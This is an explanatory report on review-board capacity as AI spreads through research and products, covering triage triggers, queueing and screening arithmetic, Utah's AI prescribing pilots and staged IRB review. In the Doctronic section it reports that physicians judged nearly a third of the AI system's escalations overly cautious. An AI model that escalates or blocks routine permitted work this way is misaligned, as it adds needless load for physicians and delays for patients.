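# Review capacity when nearly every project contains AI

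## What review bodies do and how AI adds to their load

Many projects need permission from someone other than the people who run them. A researcher who wants to interview patients must usually get approval from an ethics committee first. The maker of certain AI systems will need a certificate before selling them in the European Union, and a hospital department that wants new software may need approval from one of the hospital's own committees. Committees, certifiers and regulators that approve or check projects are *review bodies*. A *submission* is an application to a review body or a request to change a project that the body has already approved.

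Review bodies cannot give every submission the same care, so they use *triage*, giving some submissions more, earlier or more expert review than others. A *trigger* is a fact about a project that determines its level of review. "Involves prisoners" is an old trigger in American research review. "Contains AI" is a newer candidate, and its usefulness depends on few projects containing AI.

### Who checks what

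A *review board* checks research on people. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries call it a research ethics committee. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to society and to future patients. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues point out in *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025) that members can do this only if they understand a study's methods well enough to foresee what might go wrong.

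The main American rules are in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a regulation of the Department of Health and Human Services. A review board needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose concerns are mainly non-scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. A bioethics researcher interviewed in Kusterbeck's *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (2025) says that in practice the members are clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, and that many boards have no ethicist. The board may invite outside experts, who cannot vote. It can approve a study, demand changes as a condition of approval, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.

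American boards review research at three levels, and much depends on whether a study poses *minimal risk*, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. *Exempt* research falls outside most of the rules. Interviews often qualify if nobody could readily identify the speakers from the researcher's records, or if a leak would do them no real damage. *Expedited* review, by one or a few experienced members, covers minor changes to approved studies and certain kinds of minimal-risk research. These reviewers cannot reject a study. Under the Energy Department's parallel rule, in FindLaw's *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research*, only the ordinary procedure, *full-board* review, can end in disapproval. For the full board to approve a study, a majority of members must attend a meeting and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

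The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, places the heaviest duties on *high-risk systems*, places transparency duties on some others, and imposes few duties on the rest. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, if it is itself such a product, or if its use is on a list in the Act. That list, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute as *Annex III*, includes credit scoring, filtering job applications and triaging emergency patients. The Act makes exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and none of the high-risk duties applies before December 2027.

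A high-risk system must then undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this alone, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. For some biometric systems, and for many products that already need outside assessment, a *notified body* does it. This is an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose.

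A notified body examines an AI system much more closely than a review board does. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management and the system's technical documents, and where relevant it gets full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only after every other reasonable means has failed. If the system falls short, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why, and a provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. The staff must be independent of the companies they assess and may not sell them advice. The European Commission's *Article 31* also requires a notified body to have technical, legal and scientific staff with AI knowledge permanently available, which American review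 boards are not required to have.

The internal AI committee is the least formal of these bodies. A hospital or company sets one up to vet the tools it wants to buy, build or switch on, and management decides how much power it has. In the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the chief information officer of CommonSpirit Health, a chain of 150 hospitals, describes a 25-member committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics and finance. The committee dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, because the vendor could not meet its terms on patient data. Batchelder and Dale (2026), in a sponsored article published by the American Hospital Association, report that some members of the committee at North Country Hospital, a small hospital in rural Vermont, had little or no experience with AI before they joined.

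### Three sources of load

The most obvious way AI adds to review bodies' load is that more projects contain it. Kerasidou and colleagues report that the University of Oxford's central ethics committee began to review its own practices in 2023 because a growing volume of research either used AI or aimed to build it. Schwamm, a health-system executive who chairs an AI committee, told HealthLeaders that about 15% of his system's digital health applications were "overtly enabled with AI" and that the figure could be 60% a year later. That is one person's guess about one organisation. The word "overtly" matters because AI also arrives inside software that a hospital already owns. Batchelder and Dale list the electronic health record among the "many doors" through which AI enters, and a vendor's update can bring it into a project that nobody proposed as an AI project.

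Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines as uses that could significantly affect such things as people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.

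Boards may also lack the expertise to review AI. A board that has reviewed drug trials for thirty years may have no idea what to ask about a model's training data. Cornell's IRB administrator, Vanessa McCaffery, told an annual meeting of research-ethics professionals that she had been learning about AI on her own and was "kind of the AI nerd on the IRB staff right now", according to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). Cornell had also brought its chief information security officer and a liaison to its lawyers into board meetings. That was nearly three years ago, and a small college may have neither person. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) presented the review method described in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* at more than 28 institutions and conferences, and requests for training in AI were among the most common responses. People who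 attend such a talk are likely to want training, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the gap is, though it fits what board officials describe.

An AI project can also need the same scarce reviewer several times. Participants in an Oxford workshop noted that the best technique may change between a study's approval and its start, and American boards must approve a change before researchers make it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. Eto and colleagues propose that a team file a modification when its model moves from learning on old data to having people test its output.

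The third source is the use of AI to write submissions, whether or not the project itself contains AI. The work of drafting a protocol limits how many a team will send in, and AI weakens that limit. Thomas Harter, who chairs the board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, told Kusterbeck that members had begun to notice protocols that departed from the house format and did not sound right, and had concluded that AI wrote them. The board now asks applicants whether they used it. Harter also worries that investigators rely on the board to catch errors while the board relies on investigators to have got the science right. A fluent draft with invented references can get past both. Checking for such problems takes time, so AI drafting may increase the minutes per submission as well as the number of submissions. Nobody has a good count of AI use. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, another official in the same article,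 said that institutions will not know how much AI shapes research design until they require disclosure.

These pressures call for different remedies. Recruiting a machine-learning specialist eases a board's shortage of expertise but doesn't reduce a large number of AI-drafted questionnaires, and limiting how many submissions a team may send still leaves the board without anyone who can assess the hard ones. Many boards also have few staff, and some American board offices consist of one person. Only administrative records can show whether the load has lengthened *turnaround time*, the time from submission to decision, or produced a *backlog* of submissions waiting longer than a body normally needs.

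Language models could also help reviewers. In *AI-assisted review*, a model checks, summarises, sorts or comments on submissions for human reviewers. The obvious risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is worse when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to challenge that output.

### AI as the thing studied, AI as a tool

When researchers say a project "uses AI", they may be building or testing an AI system, or they may be using one as a tool, as they would a spreadsheet. Kerasidou and colleagues contrast the development of an AI diagnostic tool with a study that uses AI only to help turn its findings into art. Four invented projects show how much the phrase covers.

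**Project A** is an interview study that uses an AI tool only to transcribe recorded conversations. The risk comes mostly from what people say on the recordings, and would be slight for a study of commuting and serious for a study of drug dealing. The tool adds a question about where the audio goes and who keeps it. Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, told a meeting of review-board staff that the question for AI, as for any other online tool, is whether the researcher has the rights, permissions and security to send the data there. Answering it requires knowledge of data security but hardly any knowledge of machine learning.

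**Project B** trains a model on past hospital scans after the hospital has removed the patients' names. AI is the object of study, but no patient's care changes. In the US the project can be exempt if the researchers record nothing that readily identifies the patients, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them. Eto and colleagues put such work in the first of their three stages, when a model is being trained but not yet used to advise anyone. They add that protecting privacy is not enough even at this stage, because the scans may poorly represent the patients on whom the model is eventually used. A board chair at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, said in Report on Research Compliance that a model may also retain private information after it leaves the hospital's servers.

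**Project C** is a trial in which a model's output decides which emergency patients doctors see first. A wrong output can leave a sick person in the waiting room. Eto and colleagues would place the trial in their third stage, real-world use, which gets the most oversight. The European Commission's draft examples classify a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, but place software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords, without classifying them, outside the emergency category.

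**Project D** is a company's tool that ranks job applicants. It has no volunteer participants, and no American review board will see it unless the company is doing research in the regulatory sense. In its draft examples on hiring, the European Commission classifies ranking tools as high-risk, but not tools that only schedule interviews, which it considers a narrow procedural task. Even so, D's maker would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Probably no one else would look at the tool before it goes into use, except an internal committee if the company has one.

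### Why "contains AI" stops working as a trigger

All four projects contain AI. A board or committee that refers every project containing AI to a specialist sends A to the same specialist as C, and the specialist spends hours reviewing transcription software.

Using AI as a trigger for closer review becomes less useful as more projects contain it. Suppose a body receives 1,000 submissions a year, of which 60 are risky enough to deserve a close look. In an early year, 50 submissions contain AI, and 20 of these are risky because teams using AI at that point are mostly trying something new. The trigger is useful then, since 40% of AI submissions are risky, compared with 6% of all submissions. Some years later, 950 submissions contain AI, including 57 of the 60 risky ones. The risky share is now 6% with or without AI, so the presence of AI no longer helps reviewers find risky projects. A specialist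 with 100 hours a year could spend two hours on each AI project in the early year, but has only about six minutes for each in the later one.

Schwamm seems to have anticipated this, since his forecast of 60% was his reason for not setting up a separate governance structure for AI. Participants in the Oxford workshop reached a similar view about research review. They held that the presence of AI in a proposal should not by itself set the level of scrutiny, and that treating every AI protocol as high-risk would cause needless delay. The workshop lasted half a day at one university, and it included AI researchers who had applied for ethics approval and had an interest in lighter review. However, committee members also attended, and the argument does not depend on who made it.

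Donella Comeau, vice chair of the Mass General Brigham board, however, complained in the same newsletter that boards treated most AI research like any other research and often classed it as minimal risk or exempt. She thought ordinary review misses some features of AI, such as behaviour that nobody specified and that is hard to explain after an injury. If boards drop the AI trigger without replacing it, some risky AI projects will become *missed cases*, which triage sends to light review or to none. She also said that boards often do not get complete disclosures, partly because companies guard their methods, so a trigger that relies on applicants to declare their AI will catch nearly all AI projects but still miss some.

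A and C differ in how the output affects a person and how soon. Eto and colleagues base their stages on this difference, and the Oxford workshop recommended research into types of AI use so that the university could write criteria for high and low risk. A trigger based on these effects is harder to apply than "contains AI". An applicant can tick a box for that in a second, but someone has to read and understand the submission to judge whether a model's output will influence a decision about a patient or a job applicant.

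## What queueing and screening arithmetic predicts

A trigger determines how many submissions reach each reviewer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the resulting delay. Delay grows slowly while reviewers have plenty of spare time and steeply once they have little.

### A board that can decide 50 submissions a month

Imagine a board that can decide 50 submissions a month if it always has one to work on. Submissions arrive at random, and the board takes them one at a time in order of arrival. Some reviews last longer than others, and the time a review has already taken gives no clue to how much remains. For this queue, the simplest with random arrivals,

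mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

The formula follows from two equations for the mean time *T*, in months. If a new submission finds an average of *L* others ahead of it, and each submission needs 1/50 of a month, then *T* = (*L* + 1)/50. In a steady queue, *L* also equals the monthly arrivals multiplied by *T* (Little's law). With 40 arrivals a month, *T* = (40*T* + 1)/50, so *T* is a tenth of a month, or three days.

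With 48 arrivals, the time is 15 days. Submissions have risen by a fifth, which has made the time five times as long. The board's idle time has fallen from 20% to 4%. The board needs some idle time to clear the backlog from busy weeks, because it cannot save unused hours from quiet ones.

With 55 arrivals a month, the queue keeps growing by five submissions a month and reaches about 60 after a year. A researcher who applies at that point waits about 36 days, and one who applies a month later waits three days longer.

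Suppose that every project containing AI also goes to a specialist who can handle 10 a month. When 5 of the board's 40 monthly submissions contain AI, the specialist's step takes six days on average. At 8 it takes 15 days, and at 9 it takes a month. Once 38 of the 40 contain AI, the specialist's queue grows by 28 projects a month. After a year, 336 projects are waiting, which would take the specialist nearly three years to review.

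The board's step still takes three days, so someone tracking only the board's speed would not notice a problem. Doubling the board's capacity would cut that step to half a day, but the specialist's queue would grow as before. If the specialist reads first, the board looks underused, because each month it receives only the 2 projects without AI and the 10 that the specialist finishes.

### Where real boards depart from the model

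If a full board meets once a month, a submission that arrives on a random day waits an average of 15 days for the next meeting, even if the board has nothing else to review. If the agenda closes two weeks before the meeting, the average wait is 29 days. Expedited review avoids this wait because one experienced member can read a submission on any day. For a minor change to an approved study, moving from the full board to expedited review may save more time than adding any number of board members.

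Boards also send submissions back. If each round of review returns a share *p* of submissions, and the new versions take just as long to review, the mean total time is 1 / (capacity × (1 − *p*) − arrivals). With 40 new submissions a month, a 10% return rate doubles the three days to six. A 20% return rate uses up all the spare capacity, and the queue never reaches a steady length. Second readings are usually shorter than first ones, which reduces this effect, but badly checked AI drafts could raise the return rate. The staged method that Eto and colleagues propose also brings a project back at least once as its model moves towards real use.

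Review times may also vary more than the simple model allows. Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014), a set of teaching notes from the Israeli university, gives the general formula for one server:

mean wait before service = mean service time × *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*)/2.

Here *u* is the share of time the server is busy, and *v* is the variance of service times divided by the square of their mean. In the simple model, *v* is 1, and with 48 arrivals a month the wait before review begins is 14.4 days. The review itself adds 0.6 days. If every review took the same time, *v* would be 0 and the wait would halve to 7.2 days. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, *v* would be 4 and the wait would be 36 days. A board that reviews both interview studies that use transcription software and trials in emergency departments has a high *v*. AI projects could therefore lengthen its queue even if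 the number of submissions and the average review time stayed the same.

The least realistic prediction is the endless queue at 55 arrivals. In practice, reviewers work evenings and spend less time on each submission, and some researchers give up. An overloaded body may report steady turnaround times while its reviews become less thorough, so turnaround times alone cannot show whether it is coping.

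### Four levers

A body that wants to shorten its queue can add capacity, cut demand, shorten each review or reorder the queue. For the board with 48 arrivals and a capacity of 50, adding 10% more capacity cuts the mean time from 15 days to 4.3, receiving 10% fewer submissions cuts it to 4.4, and making each review 10% shorter cuts it to 4.0. For a board this close to its limit, each of these small changes reduces the mean time a lot, and by about the same amount.

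By contrast, the specialist who receives 38 projects a month and has time for 10 would still fall further behind after a 10% improvement. It would take four such specialists to exceed the inflow. Unless a body can hire on that scale, it has to refer fewer projects, which means using a better trigger than "contains AI".

Reordering the review queue takes almost no effort, but when all reviews take about the same time on average, it only shortens the wait for some projects by lengthening it for others.

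### Who should go first

Cobham (1954), an analyst with the US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group, worked out how much each group gains and loses in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*. One of his examples was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones. In his model a new arrival overtakes everything of lower priority in the line but never interrupts a job that has started. It must wait for the job in progress, for the waiting jobs of its own class or higher, and for any higher-class jobs that arrive in the meantime. With one server, this comes to

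mean wait = *R* / [(1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)].

*R* is the mean time left on the job in progress, counted as zero if the server is free. *A* is the share of capacity that higher-priority classes use, and *B* is *A* plus the share that the job's own class uses. The table applies the formula to priority classes of different sizes on the board with 48 arrivals and a capacity of 50.

| Share of submissions given priority | Wait for these | Wait for the rest |
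|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4 days |
| 5% | 0.6 days | 15.1 days |
| 23.5% | 0.7 days | 18.6 days |
| 95% | 6.5 days | 164 days |

The average wait over all submissions is 14.4 days in every row. A small priority class gets through almost at once and delays each other submission by less than a day. If the board gives priority to everything that contains AI, and 95% of submissions do, a risky trial waits ten times as long as it would in a class of 5%. The few projects without AI wait more than five months for no good reason. Cobham advised in general that a system should keep its top class as small as possible and its top-priority jobs short, because long ones delay everyone. Keeping those jobs short is hard for review bodies, because their riskiest submissions tend to take the longest.

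Priority makes little difference when there is spare review capacity. With 20 arrivals a month instead of 48, the average wait in both classes is less than a day, however many submissions get priority.

When submissions arrive faster than a board can review them, putting the important cases first keeps those cases moving. If 55 submissions arrive each month and the board reviews the riskiest 5% first, these still wait less than a day, while the queue of the others grows without limit. Cobham had claimed that his formula for waiting times under priority also holds in this case, but Cobham (1955), in *Letter to the Editor—Priority Assignment—A Correction*, withdrew the claim for a single server. The formula counts low-priority work that the server never reaches, so for this board it overstates the wait of the risky cases by about a tenth. Kesten and Runnenburg, in *Priority in waiting line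 problems*, treated the overloaded case separately and derived the waits by another method.

Cobham's formula gives the effect of a given priority order. To choose the best order, queueing theorists use the *cμ rule* (*μ* is the Greek letter mu), where *c* is the cost of delaying a job for one unit of time and *μ* is the number of such jobs a server can finish per unit of time. The server always takes the waiting job with the highest product of the two. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) traces the idea to Smith, who considered a fixed set of jobs, and to Cox and Smith, who proved it for jobs that arrive at random. In Technion's worked example, one type of customer costs $3 a minute to keep waiting and can be served at 10 a minute, while the other costs $5 a minute and can be served at 5 a minute. The products are 30 and 25, so the $3 customers go first.

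Applied to a review board, the rule often puts quick cases ahead of risky ones. Suppose a questionnaire needs one hour of review and an emergency-department trial needs ten. If the questionnaire goes first, the trial waits an hour, and in the opposite order the questionnaire waits ten. The trial should go first only if delaying it by an hour does more than ten times as much harm as delaying the questionnaire by an hour. The difference may well be smaller than that, because a trial that has not started cannot hurt anyone. The delay falls on the researchers and the patients who might benefit from the result.

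Delay can do more harm when a project is already running. When a hospital reports that a triage model has ranked a very sick patient last, every day in the queue may expose more patients to the same fault, so *c* is large and the report should go to the front. Risk is a good reason for a longer and more expert review, but it is a reason for an earlier one only if waiting lets harm continue.

A strict quick-first policy can leave a hard case waiting for months while easy ones keep overtaking it. Van Mieghem deals with this by letting the cost of delay rise as a job waits. The server compares the oldest job in each class by its current cost of delay, so a neglected case moves up. He proved that this version comes close to the lowest possible total cost when the system runs near full capacity, provided that costs never rise more slowly as the wait lengthens. A board could apply it with a spreadsheet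 listing each case's arrival date and a rough estimate of its review time.

Cobham's advice to keep the top class small also has a counterexample. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* examines how to divide customers into two priority classes to minimise the total cost of waiting. The best upper class can always include everyone who is "no worse than average", and under heavy load it includes almost everyone, so the system in effect sends only a few long or unhurried jobs to the back. A body that wants fast decisions on a handful of urgent reports should follow Cobham, but one that wants to reduce the total burden on applicants may do better to set aside the few submissions that are slowest to review and least urgent.

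An AI specialist can usually do ordinary reviews too, so a board must also decide which reviews the specialist should do first. Saghafian and Veatch (2016), in *A cµ Rule for Two-Tiered Parallel Servers*, analyse a system in which some jobs suit only one server and others suit any server. Their rule gives priority to the jobs that only one server can do. A board that followed it would keep its specialist on trials like Project C, which tests a model that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, and would send Project A, which uses transcription software, to whoever is free.

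### Triage as a screening test

Triage can be judged like a medical screening test, by how many risky projects it catches and how many safe ones it clears. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are seriously risky, and a form, clerk or program flags some projects for close review and clears the rest. If this sorter catches 90% of the risky projects and clears 80% of the safe ones, then on average it flags 23.5 projects per 100, of which 4.5 are risky and 19 are safe, and misses 0.5 risky ones. About one in five flagged projects is risky, compared with one in twenty before sorting.

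If 95 of the 100 projects contain AI, the "contains AI" trigger flags 95. If AI is as common in risky projects as in safe ones, the trigger catches an average of 4.75 of the five risky projects, slightly more than the sorter does, because it flags almost every project. Only 5% of the flagged projects are risky, the same share as in the whole pile.

The comparison depends on how many problems the review finds once a project is flagged. A specialist with 40 hours for every 100 projects can spend 1.7 hours on each of 23.5 projects, or 25 minutes on each of 95. For the AI trigger to do better, the 25-minute review would have to find at least 95% as many of the problems as the 1.7-hour review. That is plausible if the problem is a missing data agreement, but hard to believe if it is a flaw in how a model ranks patients.

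False alarms lengthen the specialist's queue. Of the board's 40 submissions a month, the sorter flags 9.4. The specialist can handle 10 a month, and the specialist's step takes 50 days on average. With a sorter that also catches 90% of the risky projects but clears 90% of the safe ones, only 5.6 are flagged a month and the step takes a week. A more cautious sorter that catches 98% of the risky projects but clears only half of the safe ones flags 21 a month, more than twice what the specialist can handle. The specialist's capacity therefore limits how cautious the sorter can be. All of these rates are assumptions, and classification studies are needed to find the rates that real sorters achieve.

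### Checking what the sorter clears

A body can guard against missed cases by reading a random sample of the projects the sorter has cleared. In the example, 76.5 of every 100 projects are cleared and 0.5 of those are risky, a rate of about 0.65%, or one in 153. The chance of finding at least one risky project in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)^*n*, which passes 95% at about 460 checks.

The example board clears about 31 submissions a month, so 460 checks would take 15 months if the board read every cleared submission. If it sampled 10%, the checks would take more than twelve years, and it would catch a missed case about once every four years, even though the sorter misses two or three a year.

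Random checks are thus a poor way to catch missed cases and mainly serve to measure how common they are, which itself takes many checks. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find nothing, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 100 clean checks, the risky share of the cleared pile could still be almost 3%, the share that would remain if the sorter had missed nearly half of the risky projects.

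Planted cases give a faster answer. If a body slips 29 known risky submissions into the ordinary flow and the sorter flags them all, the body can be 95% confident that the sorter catches at least 90% of similar projects. But staff can only plant the kinds of risk they have thought of, while a random sample can also turn up kinds that nobody expected. Both methods also assume that the checker recognises a risky project on sight.

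### Stepped-down checking in Utah

Reviewers can also start by checking every case, then check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes drugs. The state's AI policy office lets companies operate temporarily outside some of the normal rules. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule.

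| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | – |

According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026), the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state before it can move on. It also sends the state monthly reports.

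The schedule cuts the number of physician reviews per prescription from two to one and then to about a tenth. The number of patients limits what each gate can establish. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. The same result in 500 patients rules out rates above about 0.6%, or one in 170. An agreement rate of 95 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 89% to 98%. That may be enough for acne creams, and the company says it chose acne because treatment is low-risk and well understood. The same gates would establish very little for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

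Reviewing every side effect gives stage 3 a second way to find errors that does not depend on which cases happen to be sampled. This works because a bad reaction to a cream is visible and the patient can report it. A research ethics board could do the same for a drug trial, but less easily for a project that leaks records or underrates one group of patients, because the people affected may never find out.

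An older Utah pilot shows how long the first stage can last. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures belonged to later phases. After seven months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026). The pilot has therefore saved them little work so far.

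Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it said it had heard of only after the system went live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply from the state's licensing division and AI policy office. For the acne pilot, the policy office brought board members into the design.

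In Doctronic's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The company's own physicians, who did the reviewing, called 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about nine in every 100 cases. The state has since begun an independent review. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the agreement figures collected so far will apply to a version no longer in use, and some of the checking will have to start again.

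The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic does not have to meet Nolla's 95% target, but if it did, it would miss it at 91% and meet it at 97%. Anyone who sets such a target has to decide beforehand whether a renewal counts as agreed when only the second physician approves it.

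## How research ethics boards sort AI projects

American review boards sorted submissions by risk long before many projects used AI, and the federal rules they follow do not mention AI. A study's level of review depends on what researchers do to people, what they record about them and how much harm could follow. Some universities have added review stages and questions for AI projects. These cover projects that the federal rules do not, but they also give reviewers more to read.

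### Federal rules and reviewers' time

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then under another name, issued its first regulations on research with people in 1974. Five years later it proposed that boards at the institutions it funded should review nearly all research on people there, whoever paid for it. Most of the almost 100 commenters on this point objected. HHS (1981) dropped the idea and instead exempted most surveys, interviews, observation of public behaviour and studies of existing records. It expected this to reduce boards' workload significantly, which would help institutions recruit members and let boards "concentrate more productively on projects which most deserve IRB attention". The same rule allowed expedited review of minor changes and certain minimal-risk studies.

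Fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the rules in 1991, which is why Americans call them the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rules stayed almost unchanged until 2017, while health researchers came to rely more on analysing data and less on meeting patients. HHS and the other agencies revised the rules that year to strengthen the protection of research subjects and reduce the burden on researchers.

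| Route | Began | Who decides | Time it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 1981, wider since 2019 | Each institution chooses | Most such studies need no board review |
| Exemption with limited review | 2019 | The chair or an experienced member | The reviewer checks only privacy, consent or both |
| Expedited review | 1981, present list from 1998 | The chair or experienced members | The study does not wait for a meeting |
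| Full-board review | 1974 | A majority at a meeting | None, though since 2019 fewer studies need a yearly re-review |
| Single board for multi-site studies | 2020 | One board for all American sites | One review replaces several |

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) exempts eight kinds of research: ordinary classroom practices; tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour; brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who have agreed to them; new uses of existing data; federal studies of public programmes; taste tests; the storage of identifiable data for future research; and research on those stored data. The last two require broad consent, which people give in advance for general kinds of future research. If interview records identify the speakers and a leak could harm them, the study can be exempt only after a reviewer checks the privacy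 protections, so some exempt studies still take up a reviewer's time.

HHS (1998) lists nine categories of research eligible for expedited review, the last two of which apply only to re-reviews of approved studies. The list does not mention software, but several categories fit AI projects. One covers existing records from medical treatment, such as old scans. Another covers interviews, surveys and "human factors evaluation", which could include a study in which doctors rate a model's suggestions. But a study that evaluates whether a medical device is safe and effective generally cannot go through expedited review, even if regulators have already cleared the device for another use. A trial of a diagnostic model may therefore need review by the whole board, rather than one member, if the model counts as a medical device.

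In 1998 HHS warned reviewers not to assume that a study posed minimal risk because it was on the expedited review list. The 2018 text reverses this default, allowing a reviewer to expedite a listed study unless the reviewer determines that the risk is more than minimal. The change matters most when reviewers know too little to judge the risk, because a member who cannot tell how a model might fail may make no determination, which leaves the study in expedited review. The old warning still appears beside the list, so a cautious board can follow it instead. The 2018 text also requires HHS to evaluate the list at least every eight years, but in 2026 the department's website still carried the 1998 version.

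The revision also ended the routine yearly re-review of studies eligible for the expedited route. Eto and colleagues list annual re-review as one benefit of bringing early model-building to a board, but they attribute it to the separate rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which cover research on medical products. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule but has not finished doing so.

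A study at ten hospitals could once need approval from ten boards. When HHS proposed the single-board rule, the trade publication CenterWatch reported that it would cover most multi-site trials and that the agency funding the research would choose the board. The final version, which COGR's *Common Rule Overview* (2017) calls "mandated single IRB review", has applied since January 2020. The rule can replace ten reviews of an AI trial with one, but the quality of that review then depends on whether the board knows what to ask about a model.

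### Projects that only use data

A team training a model often needs people's records but never meets them. Under the Common Rule, someone is a human subject only if researchers interact with them or use private information from which the researchers could readily identify them. If a hospital removes the names from its scans before sharing them, the research usually falls outside the rule. Research using identifiable records can also be exempt when the federal health-privacy law governs their use, though that law normally requires the patients' permission or a waiver from a board.

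The Congressional Research Service asks whether these protections are enough when researchers use private records to build AI. Some commentators argue that AI makes it easier to identify people from records without names. The revised rule already requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years and to list techniques that can make anonymous data identifiable.

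Under the rules, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. If a model learns from scans that include few older people and later misses tumours in elderly patients, the harm falls on people who were never in the study, and a board that reads its remit strictly could ignore it. Eto and colleagues worry that AI shifts risk from a study's subjects to the larger population its decisions affect, so they want boards to check the training data as well as privacy. Boards have some legal basis for checking the data, because they must check that the research design is sound, but they would be stretching a rule about risks to subjects if they used it to address harm to future patients.

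HHS is considering further exemptions for low-risk research and lighter review of very small changes to approved studies, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The proposal was still unpublished on September 20, 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan. Lighter review of small changes could save boards a lot of work on AI projects, whose models change often, but someone would have to decide when retraining a model counts as a small change.

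### Stages based on what happens to the output

Eto and colleagues sort AI projects by how close a model's output comes to a decision about a person. Researchers first write down what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions people may and may not base on it. In one example, a model predicts which university students will struggle. Advisers may use its scores to offer help, but nobody may use them for enrolment, grades or discipline. If advisers later move students to other courses because of the scores, the project has gone beyond what the board approved.

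In stage 1, researchers train the model on existing data, and nobody who could act on its output sees it. The board checks where the data came from, whether the consent is adequate, whether the data represent the people the model is meant to serve, and whether the science is sound. After this stage, researchers may claim that the model can find patterns in old data, but not that it helps doctors or advisers.

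In stage 2, people examine the output but do not act on it. For example, advisers might rate the scores of past or invented students, which stay out of official records. Eto and colleagues recommend a more rigorous review here, covering the model's error rates, its performance in different demographic groups and its response to misleading inputs. In medical research, the board also decides whether the model is a medical device. For other fields, they propose a parallel test of whether the system meaningfully influences decisions about people's rights, opportunities, treatment, evaluation or access to services.

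It can be hard to tell whether an output influences a decision. A doctor who rates a model's predictions in the morning may struggle to forget them when treating the same patients that afternoon. Eto and colleagues advise keeping the test away from live patient records, which removes most of that risk, but the board has to read the protocol closely to know whether the researchers have done so.

A project enters stage 3 once the model's output influences real decisions. The board then requires that participants and professionals can override the model without penalty, and that researchers tell participants AI is involved, unless the study has a good reason to wait until afterwards. The researchers must also plan how to monitor the model and how to switch it off. The monitoring plan sets out the measures, the person responsible and the thresholds at which the team will change or stop the study.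 A project can move back to an earlier stage when researchers rebuild the model.

### One stage at a time at the University of Washington

The University of Washington adopted a version of these stages in August 2025. Its guidance covers projects led by School of Medicine researchers that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. Stage 1 and stage 2 studies usually qualify for expedited review, since they do not affect anyone's care and tend to pose minimal risk. Stage 3 studies are more likely to go to the full board, especially when they directly affect treatment. Board staff generally consult AI experts on stages 2 and 3.

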